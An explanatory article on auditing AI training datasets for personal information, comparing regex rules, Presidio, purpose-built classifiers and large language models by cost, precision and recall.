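# Auditing training datasets for people and personal information before a model is trained

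## What does an audit for people and personal information look for?

An audit for people and personal information is a systematic search of a dataset for traces of real people, such as faces, voices, names, home addresses, phone numbers, medical details and passport scans. Developers train language models, image generators and speech systems on very large collections of text, pictures and recordings, mostly from the web, and these collections contain such traces. The auditor estimates how much of each kind the dataset contains and, if they can change the dataset, decides what to delete or mask. Masking means replacing an identifier with a placeholder, or blurring a face, and keeping the rest.

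These datasets are too large for anyone to read in full. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues examined ten corpora, the largest of which has 3.9 billion documents. They point out that people who build corpora typically describe how they made them but not what is in them. Auditors therefore rely on detectors, which are rules or models that flag items likely to contain a person or personal information, and read only a small part of what is flagged.

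### From a personal page to a trained model

A designer might put her CV on her own website as an image that includes her photograph, phone number and home address. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an image gets into a model, using the example of DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images that the paper also audits.

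The CV may be on several sites before it is crawled, because image-hosting sites republish images from other sites. Hong and colleagues traced a military document containing a person's US social security number to a social media account in that person's name. The copy in CommonPool came from a second hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have kept the image out of the dataset.

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, crawls the web and publishes snapshots of it, and most open training datasets start from those snapshots. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away with a file called robots.txt. CommonPool draws on snapshots from 2014 to 2022, but many owners did not restrict AI scraping until 2023.

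A dataset curator then turns the archive into a usable dataset. For a text corpus, the curator strips each page down to its words, so a CV in text form goes straight into the file. For an image dataset, the curator builds a table in which each row has a link to an image and a caption taken from the alt-text, the short description that web pages attach to images for accessibility. This table is the first good point to check the data, because an auditor can run text detectors over the captions and links without opening the images. The check takes little computation and will catch a row whose caption is the designer's name followed by "resume", but it will miss the same CV if the caption is "portfolio page 3".

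The second point for a check, and the last before training, comes after the images are downloaded. The auditor can then make the fullest check possible by running face detection, reading text in the images with optical character recognition, and examining the metadata that cameras attach to photographs, which sometimes includes precise coordinates.

CommonPool's curators released only the table, and each user runs a script that downloads the images from their original addresses. When Hong and colleagues did this for a sample in April 2025, two years after the release, 21.4% of the links failed, but all the captions were still in the table. So if the designer takes her CV down, new users will not get the image, but they will still get her name if it was in the caption. Anyone who downloaded the dataset earlier still has both.

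After a developer trains a model on the downloaded data, an auditor can still run a weak check by prompting the model to see whether it reproduces personal information. Models sometimes memorise training examples closely enough for this to work. As Hong and colleagues say, the presence of information in the data does not guarantee that the model will leak it. A model that reproduces none under one set of prompts may also do so under another.

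Checking before training matters mostly because a developer can still easily remove what the check finds. In a dataset, the CV is a row that can be deleted. Once a model is trained, whatever it absorbed from the CV is spread across the same numerical weights as everything else it learned, and the only sure remedy is to train again without the CV. One dataset can also be used to train many models. Hong and colleagues call the dataset the "root" and the models trained on it the "leaves", and when they wrote, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times. LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, shows the problem with checking late. Its developers withdrew it in December 2023, after an outside researcher found child sexual abuse material through its links, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen had already been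 trained on parts of the original.

### Present, identifiable, sensitive

To determine whether a dataset contains personal information, auditors check whether people appear in it, whether someone could identify them, and whether the information about them is sensitive, such as their health or religion.

An audit can ask whether data shows a person, contains a name, or identifies someone, and the answers often differ. A street photograph may show forty people whom no stranger could name. A customer number contains no face or name, but it identifies one person to anyone with the company's records. A name may also belong to no real person. Hong and colleagues had to remove "Peter Pan" by hand, along with historical figures such as George Washington.

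Face detection finds faces in an image without identifying them, so a count of detected faces measures only how many people are present. Face recognition matches a face to an identity and can help establish who those people are, but an auditor who uses it has then identified the people the audit was meant to protect. For CVs, Hong and colleagues used a narrower method, looking for a public profile or news item under the same name that shared at least three details with the document, such as a job title, a city or a graduation year.

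The vocabulary also causes trouble, because three terms overlap. "Personal information" is the loosest, and covers anything that identifies or describes a particular person. "Personally identifiable information", or PII, is the American and engineering term. NIST's *PII*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, collects several official definitions, most of which cover information that can "distinguish or trace an individual's identity", alone or combined with other information. "Personal data" is the legal term in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Another glossary entry, NIST's *Personal Information*, lists all three terms as synonyms.

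In practice, engineers usually narrow personally identifiable information (PII) to types that software can search for, such as names, email addresses and card numbers. The official US definition is much wider. *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, the US government guidance, calls for a case-by-case assessment of the risk that someone can identify the individual, and expressly does not tie the term to any single category of information.

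Suppose a photograph shows a woman outside a shop. Someone has blurred her face. The caption names a small town and says that its baker is back at work after heart surgery.

A detector that looks for names, emails and ID numbers finds nothing in this item. If it also looks for place names, it flags the town, which is harmless on its own. Yet the item plainly describes a particular person, so it is personal information in the ordinary sense. It is also personal data under the GDPR if the woman is identifiable, which she is if the town has only one baker. The mention of her surgery then makes it health data, one of the special categories that the GDPR protects more strictly. Changing one word in the caption, from the town to a city of two million, might make her unidentifiable.

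A detector that looks at one item in isolation cannot settle this, because the number of bakers is not in the item. An audit that counts only listed types of PII will therefore tend to undercount personal data as the GDPR defines it. An audit can also count information that some privacy laws don't cover. A celebrity's name in a news caption certainly identifies someone, but some laws, such as California's, exempt much of what is already public. For this reason, Hong and colleagues use the term "personal information" rather than "personal data".

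### Measuring a detector

Whatever definition an auditor chooses, the detector will sometimes miss real instances or flag harmless items. Recall is the share of real instances that the detector flags, so a recall of 95% means that it misses one in twenty. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Most detectors give each item a score, and the auditor picks the threshold, or operating point, above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false alarms. A recall figure is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate or precision at the same operating point, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall.

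Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool's curators compared two face detectors and chose the free one, SCRFD, although Amazon's commercial Rekognition had better precision and recall. SCRFD had a precision of 75.87% and a recall of 90.53%, compared with 86.09% and 93.75% for Rekognition. At those rates, roughly one in four of the "faces" SCRFD flagged was not a face, and it missed roughly one real face in ten.

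Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common identifiers are in the data as well as on the detector. Suppose 1% of a million documents contain an identifier, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 documents with an identifier and 9,900 of the 990,000 without one. So 9,900 of its 19,400 flags, or 51%, are wrong.

In general, if *p* is the share of documents with an identifier, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

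precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the same detector throughout, the results per million documents are:

| Share with an identifier | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 500 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 50 | 9% |

This is why a precision figure from a test set does not carry over to a web corpus. Testers prefer test sets with many identifiers because they need examples. If half the test documents contain an identifier, this detector has a precision of 99%, but about half of its flags are still wrong on the corpus in the example.

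How much that matters depends on what the auditor does with the flags. Someone who reports the number of flags as the number of affected documents would report 19,400 when there are only 10,000. Someone who pays people to review each flag wastes half the money. But a developer who deletes every flagged document loses about 1% of the harmless material, which may be acceptable, and should worry more about the 500 affected documents that were not flagged. At the same rates, a corpus of 3.9 billion documents would contain nearly two million of these.

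Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a stricter setting lowered the false-positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 80%, precision would rise to 89%, but the number of missed documents would rise from 500 to 2,000.

### Who can inspect what

Curators are in the best position to audit, since they have the whole dataset and can still change it before anyone else has a copy. CommonPool's curators ran face detection and warned in the documentation that the dataset very probably contained sensitive material. But they also chose the detector, and nobody outside could test that choice until the dataset was public.

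Outside researchers did most of the published audits, using datasets that others had released. Elazar and colleagues built counting and search tools that can process more than 35 terabytes of text on one large machine. Hong and colleagues took a random 0.1% of CommonPool and inspected the flagged items by hand. Occasionally, people audit a dataset for their own data. Someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B asked for them to be removed, and one of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators did not host the images.

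Journalists tend to look at how the data was collected. In 2025 The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl ignored paywalls and blocks, as the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin notes in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Unlike the others, regulators have the power to demand answers. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

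These audits work far better for open datasets than for those used to train the best-known models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on five criteria for openness about their training data: whether they disclose its size, its mix of languages and its mix of subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to rebuild it. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon, met none of the criteria. IBM met all five, so the other companies' secrecy is at least partly a choice.

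Downloadable models are not much of an exception. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none comes with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. (It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together, so it can be done.)

Disclosure laws have begun to produce documents, but auditors can do little with them. The EU now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 such summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but have none. AIAL grades the summaries from A+ to F, and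 gives the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. When AIAL reviewed the summaries available in August 2026, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. Without the version, an outsider cannot look up the same pages in the public archive. The first California filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

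Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that watchdogs who don't know what data developers use cannot assess whether models are learning from sensitive material. *idSCD* (2026) presents one method for inferring which datasets a finished model was trained on, but cautions that its results are "statistical evidence rather than definitive proof". The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for a closed model.

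## How do auditors find names, addresses and numbers in text?

Auditors who have the text of a corpus can search it with written patterns, with general models that recognise names, with small models trained to find personal information, or with large language models. That is roughly the order of cost, from cheapest to dearest. An invented customer-service note shows what each method finds:

> Ines Okonjo, falconer at the Dallas airport, wants her deposit back on card 4000 1234 7680 9217. Email ines.okonjo@example.org or call 214-555-0142.

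This example treats the email address and phone number as real, although they come from ranges reserved for examples. A complete search would find the name, card number, email address and phone number. It would also find the job, which could identify the person because the airport is unlikely to employ two falconers.

### Patterns and rules

A regular expression is a pattern that matches strings of a given shape. For a US phone number, the shape is three digits, three more and then four, with optional brackets, dots or hyphens. That pattern matches 214-555-0142, but it also matches any ten-digit part number, so most of the work is writing rules that discard false matches.

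Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, describe a set of detectors called R&R, for "regexes and rules". It covers email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and US and Canadian phone numbers. It builds on the detectors that Elazar and colleagues wrote for *What's In My Big Data?*, and adds phone numbers that start with +1 and the newer, longer form of IP address. R&R keeps a phone number only if it meets these conditions:

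1. The character after the match is not a digit. Otherwise the first ten digits of a longer number could pass as a phone number.
2. The 20 characters before the match contain none of 22 warning terms, such as "isbn", "patent", "serial" and "tracking", which usually announce some other kind of number.
3. At least a tenth of the 50 characters before the match are letters. This removes numbers that sit in long dumps of figures.
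4. The area code exists, and the next three digits are a valid exchange code under the North American numbering plan.
5. The number is not on a short list of placeholders, such as 1234567890 and 3141592653 (the first digits of pi).

The rules for email addresses are simpler. An address must have something on both sides of the @, and the domain must contain a full stop but not begin or end with one.

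Each rule can also discard genuine matches. R&R's warning terms include "case" because court documents contain many case numbers, so it would drop the phone number in "In case of fire, call 214-555-0142". Auditors are unlikely to notice these errors because they mostly read what a detector has flagged.

The number 2147483647 shows how hard it is to write enough rules. It is the largest value a common integer type can hold, so it often appears in source code, but it is also a valid Dallas phone number, 214-748-3647. Subramani and colleagues give it as an example of a false match that needs further rules, although their appendix already lists it among the excluded placeholders. Excluding it means the detector will miss the number if it does belong to someone in Dallas.

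R&R has no detector for payment cards, but card numbers allow a better test than any of these rules. Issuers choose the last digit so that the whole number satisfies a checksum called the Luhn formula. The card industry's standards body, PCI SSC, explains the formula in *How can I validate if a number is a legitimate credit card* (2012). To check a number, an auditor doubles every other digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The sum of these results and the digits that were not doubled must be divisible by 10.

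In 4000 1234 7680 9217, the digits to double, from right to left, are 1, 9, 8, 7, 3, 1, 0 and 4. After doubling and subtracting, they become 2, 9, 7, 5, 6, 2, 0 and 8, which add up to 39. The other digits add up to 21. The total is 60, so the number passes. If the last digit were 8, the total would be 61 and the number would fail.

For any fifteen digits, exactly one final digit gives a valid total, so a random sixteen-digit string has a one in ten chance of passing. The check removes about 90% of the order numbers and product codes that look like card numbers, but a corpus with a million of them would still produce about 100,000 false matches. As PCI SSC points out, a pass also doesn't show that a bank issued the card. Companies use the rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number* to stop card details leaking out in documents. It gives a passing number high confidence if a suitable keyword or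 an expiry date appears within 300 characters, and low confidence otherwise.

So patterns can find the card, the email address and the phone number in the note, but they cannot find Ines Okonjo. Stantchev (2026) writes in *Hardening x402* that "no regular expression can enumerate human names". Anyone who already knows whose data they are looking for can partly get around this by searching for that person's name. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared ways of removing personal information from résumés, and gave each detector the applicant's name to search for. The auditor of a web corpus rarely has such a name, but a developer who has received a removal request does, and can search a whole corpus for it about as easily as for a phone number.

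### Models that recognise names

Named-entity recognition uses context to find names. Developers train a model on sentences in which people have marked the names of persons, places and organisations, and the model learns which positions and spellings are typical of each. In the note, "Ines Okonjo" is two capitalised words followed by a comma and an occupation, which is usually enough for the model to label it as a person, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

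The method works much less well without such context. Stantchev tested a widely used model from the open-source library spaCy on the descriptions and web addresses that AI agents send along with payments. The model could label "John Smith" in a sentence but not in an address such as /records/john-smith/summary, which has no capitals or grammar. This matters for image datasets too, because each row of the table has a link as well as a caption. Stantchev suggests splitting addresses at their hyphens, underscores and full stops before running the model, though he did not test this.

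The model also labels some text as a person's name when it isn't. Yashwant and colleagues found that spaCy labeled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person and sometimes extended a name into the address on the next line. They cut every name at the line break and wrote a list of words that could not be part of a name. They say each project needs its own list. A list for warehouse résumés can be short, but one for a crawl of the whole web would be very hard to complete.

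Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, combines patterns with named-entity recognition. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, a language-processing engine first splits the text into words, finds their dictionary forms and labels the named entities. A set of "recognizers" then searches for particular types of information, some using patterns with checksums and others using the entity labels. For each match, a recognizer returns the type, the start and end positions, and a score. Another component can raise the score if a relevant word appears nearby. Presidio then drops matches that score below the user's threshold.

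According to Stantchev, the scores are weights that each recognizer assigns by its own rule. They are not probabilities. A pattern match gets 0.85, or 1.0 if a checksum confirms it, whether or not 85% of such matches are real. In an example from Microsoft, a recognizer for US postcodes gives a five-digit number a score of 0.01, which rises to 0.4 if the word "zip" is nearby. Yashwant and colleagues ran Presidio with a threshold of 0.4 and Stantchev recommends 0.5, so a postcode that scores 0.4 would be reported at the first threshold but not at the second.

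Recognizers can identify some types of number from their digits much more reliably than others. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists a checksum for payment cards, international bank account numbers and the British health service's patient numbers. US social security numbers have no checksum, so Presidio relies on only the pattern and the surrounding words. A US bank account number can be any string of 8 to 17 digits, so the card number in the note would also fit if someone typed it without spaces. Presidio's documentation warns that any nine-digit number could be a driver's licence number, and suggests that users turn off recognizers they do not need.

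In the note, Presidio should find the name, card number, email address and phone number, and flag "Dallas" as a location. It leaves "Falconer" in the text. Yashwant and colleagues say that a name with a job title and an employer is often enough to find a person, and here the job and employer would be enough without the name.

### Classifiers trained for the task

Presidio's language model was trained to label names in general. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download, was built only to mark personal information and secrets such as passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

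OpenAI first trained an ordinary language model, which predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. It then replaced the model's output layer so that the model scores labels instead of possible next tokens, and changed the model to use up to 128 tokens on either side of each token. OpenAI trained the modified model on a mixture of public and synthetic text. A model from the GPT-5 family labeled the public text that had no labels.

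Privacy Filter has eight categories: private persons, private addresses, private emails, private phone numbers, private URLs, private dates, account numbers and secrets. The definitions cover only phone numbers associated with a private person. A company's support line has the same format as a private person's number, so the classifier has to use context to tell them apart, which a pattern that matches only the format can't do.

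Each category has four tags to mark where an item starts and stops: begin, inside, end and single, which is for an item one token long. Eight categories make 32 tags, and a background tag for everything else brings the total to 33 classes. The model gives every token 33 scores in one pass through the text. If each word in the note were one token, the right tags would be "begin person" for "Ines", "end person" for "Okonjo" and background for "falconer".

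Taking the highest-scoring tag for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose that "Ines" scores 2.0 for background, 1.8 for begin and 1.0 for single, while "Okonjo" scores 0.5 for background, 2.5 for end and 1.9 for single. The highest scores are background for "Ines" and end for "Okonjo", which would be a name that ends without having begun. Privacy Filter therefore uses a constrained Viterbi decoder, which considers only valid sequences of tags and picks the one with the highest total. With these invented scores, the valid sequences are:

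| Tags for "Ines Okonjo" | Total score | Total with a charge of 2.0 for each name |
|---|---|---|
| Begin, end | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Background, single | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Single, single | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Background, background | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Single, background | 1.5 | −0.5 |

"Begin, end" ranks first in the middle column, so the decoder marks the full name. Comparing every sequence would be impossible for a longer text, since even 100 tokens have 33<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, counting the invalid ones. The Viterbi algorithm avoids this by moving through the text from left to right and keeping, for each tag, only the best sequence so far that ends in it. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text.

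The last column shows how a user can change the operating point. The decoder has six settings that make it easier or harder to start, continue or end an item. With a penalty of 2.0 for starting an item, "background, background" scores highest and the decoder misses Okonjo. A lower penalty makes the decoder more likely to start an item.

The categories are harder to change. OpenAI trained the model to focus on personal identifiers and often to skip context that is not strongly tied to a person, so it probably won't flag the falconer. An auditor who wants to flag occupations has to train it further on new examples.

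Privacy Filter is also less reliable when the words that identify a number are far away from it. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on texts in which someone says early on that "marigold" will stand for their electricity account number, and gives the number much later. The model missed more of these numbers as the gap grew. They think this is probably because its training data contained few such cases, but the model's design also sets a limit. It has eight layers, and if each passes information across at most 128 tokens, as the model card implies, information can travel at most 1,024 tokens in either direction. The model accepts texts of 128,000 tokens, so in a long document, a heading showing that the numbers below belong to patients may be too far away to have any effect, even with further training.

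GLiNER models let the user choose the categories instead of relying on a fixed set. The user supplies a text and a list of labels, such as "email" and "person", optionally with a description of each, and the model returns the matching stretches of text with confidence scores. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) presents a version with 0.3 billion parameters, trained on 4,910 synthetic texts to find 42 types of personal information. It can label overlapping stretches of text, such as a full name and the first and last names within it. Privacy Filter cannot do this, because it gives each token only one tag.

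"Job title" is not among the 42 types, but an auditor can add it and see whether the model returns "falconer". The model would presumably also return "manager" and "nurse" from other documents. Millions of people have those jobs, so a person or a program still has to decide which titles identify one person.

### Large language models as labellers

A large language model can in principle make that decision. An auditor can ask it whether a stranger could work out who the note is about, and a capable model can use the fact that airports employ few falconers. The model needs no training for the task, and the auditor can change the categories by rewriting the prompt.

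Most people who use these models as labellers give them a narrower task than finding every type of personal information. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that a model asked to find everything formatted its answers inconsistently and invented types that were not on the list. The paper's system, RECAP, therefore uses patterns to find everything with a regular format. It covers more than 300 types of information in 13 combinations of language and country, including Hindi in India and Portuguese in both Brazil and Portugal.

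In the first of its three phases, RECAP runs the patterns for the relevant country while OpenAI's GPT-4o searches the same text for names, addresses, usernames and passwords. The prompt for names includes local conventions, such as the Vietnamese order of family name, middle name and given name.

The patterns often give one number several labels, because many countries' identity, tax and account numbers look alike. In the second phase, GPT-4o reads the text and picks which of these labels best fits the context.

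The last phase removes overlaps and false alarms. If a pattern marks the 24 in "24 Lincoln Avenue" as an age, a fixed rule drops that label because the number is part of an address. For the shortest numbers, such as ages and card security codes, GPT-4o also reads one sentence on either side and confirms or rejects the label.

In the note, the patterns would find the card number, the email address and the phone number, and GPT-4o would find the name. RECAP would still miss the falconer, because it isn't told to look for jobs. The language model could probably have found this if prompted, but the division of labour that makes RECAP more reliable also limits the model to the types of information it is assigned.

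### What it costs to scan a corpus

Yashwant and colleagues timed several designs on synthetic résumés averaging 523 characters, using one ordinary workstation without a graphics processor. The patterns took 0.20 milliseconds per résumé, Presidio took 37.59, and a hybrid that used patterns for numbers and only the name-finding part of spaCy took 13.48. They also give 9,120 milliseconds as the typical time for one call to a large language model, which is only a rough comparison because that call was not made to label personal information.

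The table extends these figures to a trillion words, assuming six characters per word, including the space, and that the time grows in proportion to text length.

| Method | Time per résumé | Time for a trillion words, one processor core or one call at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.20 ms | 27 days |
| Patterns plus spaCy names | 13.48 ms | 4.9 years |
| Presidio | 37.59 ms | 13.7 years |
| Large language model | 9,120 ms | 3,300 years |

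The last row is the roughest estimate, because a company that ran its own model on many texts at once would be much faster. The other rows depend on the hardware and the texts, but Stantchev also found a large gap between patterns and models. On much shorter texts, patterns took 0.02 milliseconds and spaCy took 5.73, nearly 300 times as long.

The computation needed to search large corpora has affected which methods developers use. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open language model, states that its developers searched only for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, using regular expressions, because the data ran to hundreds of terabytes. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, also chose regular expressions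 for efficiency. The developers of its successor, Dolma 3, used a large language model as a filter, but only on parts of the data such as PDF documents.

Subramani and colleagues call tools like Presidio "infeasibly slow" for corpora of this size, which seems too strong, at least for a large company. Scanning a trillion words with Presidio would take thirteen or fourteen years on one core, or five days on a thousand cores. At five cents per core per hour, that would cost about $6,000. Scanning a hundred terabytes would cost around $100,000, compared with about $500 for patterns. A university group may not have that money, but a company that spends many millions on training a model does. The makers of Common Corpus, another open collection of training text, used Presidio with some patterns of their own.

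Purpose-built classifiers may lower the cost further. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, few enough to run on a laptop. By the usual rule of thumb of two calculations per active parameter, processing a trillion tokens would take about 10<sup>20</sup> calculations. A single graphics processor performing 10<sup>14</sup> a second would finish in 12 days. That speed is optimistic for such a small model, but a modest laboratory could manage the job even at a tenth of it. De Bourcy and colleagues list preparing training corpora among Privacy Filter's intended uses.

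Developers still rely on patterns partly because of cost and partly because the results are easier to act on. An email address or a bank account number can usually be replaced with a placeholder without much harm to the text. But names appear in nearly every news story, biography and list of references, and most of them belong there. A developer who ran Presidio on a whole corpus would get an enormous list of names with no indication of which people are private.

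*PhreshPhish* (2025), which describes a dataset of phishing websites, used a small named-entity model to find web addresses that contained a person's name, then used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to judge whether each name belonged to a public figure. It did not try to remove email addresses and phone numbers from the pages of legitimate sites, because that would have meant separating people's own details from those of customer-support desks.

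For a large corpus, a sensible compromise is to run a fast detector first and a slower one only on the documents it flags. If the first flags 1% of the documents, the second takes about a hundredth as long as it would on the whole corpus. But the slower detector never checks documents that the fast one didn't flag. For example, neither pattern matching nor a name detector would flag a note saying only that the falconer at the Dallas airport wanted her deposit back, even though her job and workplace could identify her.

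## How often are text detectors wrong?

Published error rates for text detectors vary widely, even for a single tool. Two tests from 2026 included Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector. It caught every identifier in one test and fewer than a quarter in the other. The tests used different texts and different lists of what a detector should find. An auditor needs to know which texts and list a test used before relying on its score.

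### False alarms on web text

Subramani and colleagues ran their R&R patterns, and the older ones by Elazar and colleagues, over the entire Pile, an open training corpus of 383 billion tokens. They checked 1,750 detections by hand, 250 for each type of identifier and each set of patterns. For phone numbers, the older patterns had a precision close to zero, meaning almost nothing they flagged was a phone number, while R&R had a precision of about 0.3.

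| Identifier | Correct R&R detections out of 250 | Precision in the sample | Precision over the whole Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 214 | 86% | 77% |
| IP address | 127 | 51% | 57% |
| US or Canadian phone number | 61 | 24% | 22% |
| The same, starting with +1 | 81 | 32% | 17% |

Subramani and colleagues report only the total of 483 correct detections, so the four counts are inferred from the percentages in their memorisation experiments. The last column divides their estimate of the genuine identifiers in the Pile by the number of detections. Its figures differ from the sample's, presumably because the sample drew on five kinds of source, such as academic text and dialogue, in different proportions from the Pile.

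Even with R&R's rules about area codes and warning terms, roughly three in four of the strings it flags as phone numbers are something else. Many other things are written as ten digits, whereas few strings look like an email address without being one. Masking every match would wrongly replace about a million numbers, which is a very small share of a corpus this size.

Subramani and colleagues did not measure recall in their hand-check. To do so, they would have had to read documents that no detector had flagged and mark every identifier in them. They decided against it because it would need a large pool of annotators, and showing them the text would itself expose personal information. By their figures, R&R finds about one genuine phone number per 1.2 million tokens, so someone reading random documents at 250 words a minute would need about three working years to come across a hundred.

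### Missed identifiers

Recall figures exist for a real training dataset because one group read all of it. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against US tobacco companies. Researchers use these pages to train and test document classifiers. Nine people marked the sensitive personal data by hand, including 2,342 social security numbers. Larson and Leach then ran four detectors on the machine-read text of 1,773 of the marked documents.

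Presidio found the social security number in 97% of the documents that had one, Google's tool in 93%, Amazon's in 77% and Microsoft Azure's in 70%. If Azure's rate held for the whole dataset, it would miss about 700 social security numbers. All four tools found every age, but only Google's had a detector for dates of birth, which found 82% of them. All four lacked detectors for seven of the eleven types of information that the annotators had marked, including health status, religion and place of birth. Larson and Leach note that the tools' address and phone detectors do not distinguish a home address or number from an employer's.

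Some detectors missed social security numbers because they look for a word such as "SSN" near a nine-digit number. On many forms, that word is in a column heading far above the number, and on some CVs, the number appears in brackets after the person's name with no label. Larson and Leach report only recall for these tools, so Presidio's 97% may have come with many false alarms.

De Bourcy and colleagues found that OpenAI's Privacy Filter also depends heavily on such clues. They wrote roughly 1,200 short English examples for each of three conditions: a clue before the identifier ("This is my home landline number"), a clue after it, and no clue. The table gives recall for some categories.

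| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Person's name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

Some of the misses in the last column are defensible, because Privacy Filter is meant to mark only the phone numbers of private people, and a bare number could belong to a company. But a web corpus contains many bare numbers that belong to private people, such as those in club membership lists, and an auditor should expect the filter to miss a lot of them. The low recall for addresses is harder to excuse, since most of the misses remain even when the preceding words make clear that an address follows.

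Shortened identifiers cause trouble too. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, built a synthetic benchmark with 51 types of personal information in 25 languages, and tested five detectors on 1,000 of its records. Presidio found 23% of the identifiers written out in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 78% and 84% of the partial ones. (All the detectors also had to find masked identifiers such as "[NAME]". A miss there hardly matters, because the text no longer contains the name.)

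Vats and colleagues also sorted the identifiers by sensitivity. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive group, which includes religion, health, political party and date of birth. GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Privacy Filter found 57%, but much of that came from its broad label for account numbers, and it detected religion poorly. The language models' lead may be smaller on real text, because synthetic records tend to state these details outright, as in "Religion: Catholic", while a blogger is more likely to mention that she sings at Mass.

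### How much a score depends on the test

Presidio's perfect score comes from Yashwant and colleagues, who compared it with patterns and two hybrid designs on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 pieces of personal information. The patterns missed only the 100 names of referees, and the other three designs caught everything. No design removed any of the 600 skills, employers and other terms that had to stay.

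This test was much easier than it sounds because the detectors already had each applicant's name and could find phone numbers, addresses and dates by matching patterns. Only the referees' names tested whether a model could recognise an unfamiliar name, and the 100 résumés used five such names, all in the same layout. A model that recognised only 55% of names would still have a one in twenty chance of getting all five. Yashwant and colleagues had also tailored their list of excluded words to these résumés. They warn that the 100% applies only to this corpus and expect misses on messier text.

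Larger benchmarks usually report F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the model of that name on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages, without further training. The table compares its F1 scores on some of the English benchmarks with those of Presidio and OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GPT-4o |
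|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (general synthetic text) | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Nemotron-PII (general synthetic text) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gretel (financial documents) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| SPY (medical questions) | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| SPY (legal questions) | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Privacy Filter's score on the medical questions is little more than half its score on AI4Privacy, mostly because of false alarms. It found 82% of the identifiers (recall), but only 32% of what it flagged was scored as correct (precision). In SPY, only the details of the person asking the question count as personal information, so flagging the name of the patient's brother is scored as a false alarm. When de Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter further on a tenth of SPY's training data, its F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.96 (they scored single tokens, which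 is more lenient than Uppala's method). Most of the original errors therefore seem to have been differences over what counts as personal information. An auditor would count the brother's name, so the model was right to flag it before the further training.

The financial documents are more worrying because recall on them was only 49%. Privacy Filter found formatted account numbers but missed personal details in running text, such as employers' names.

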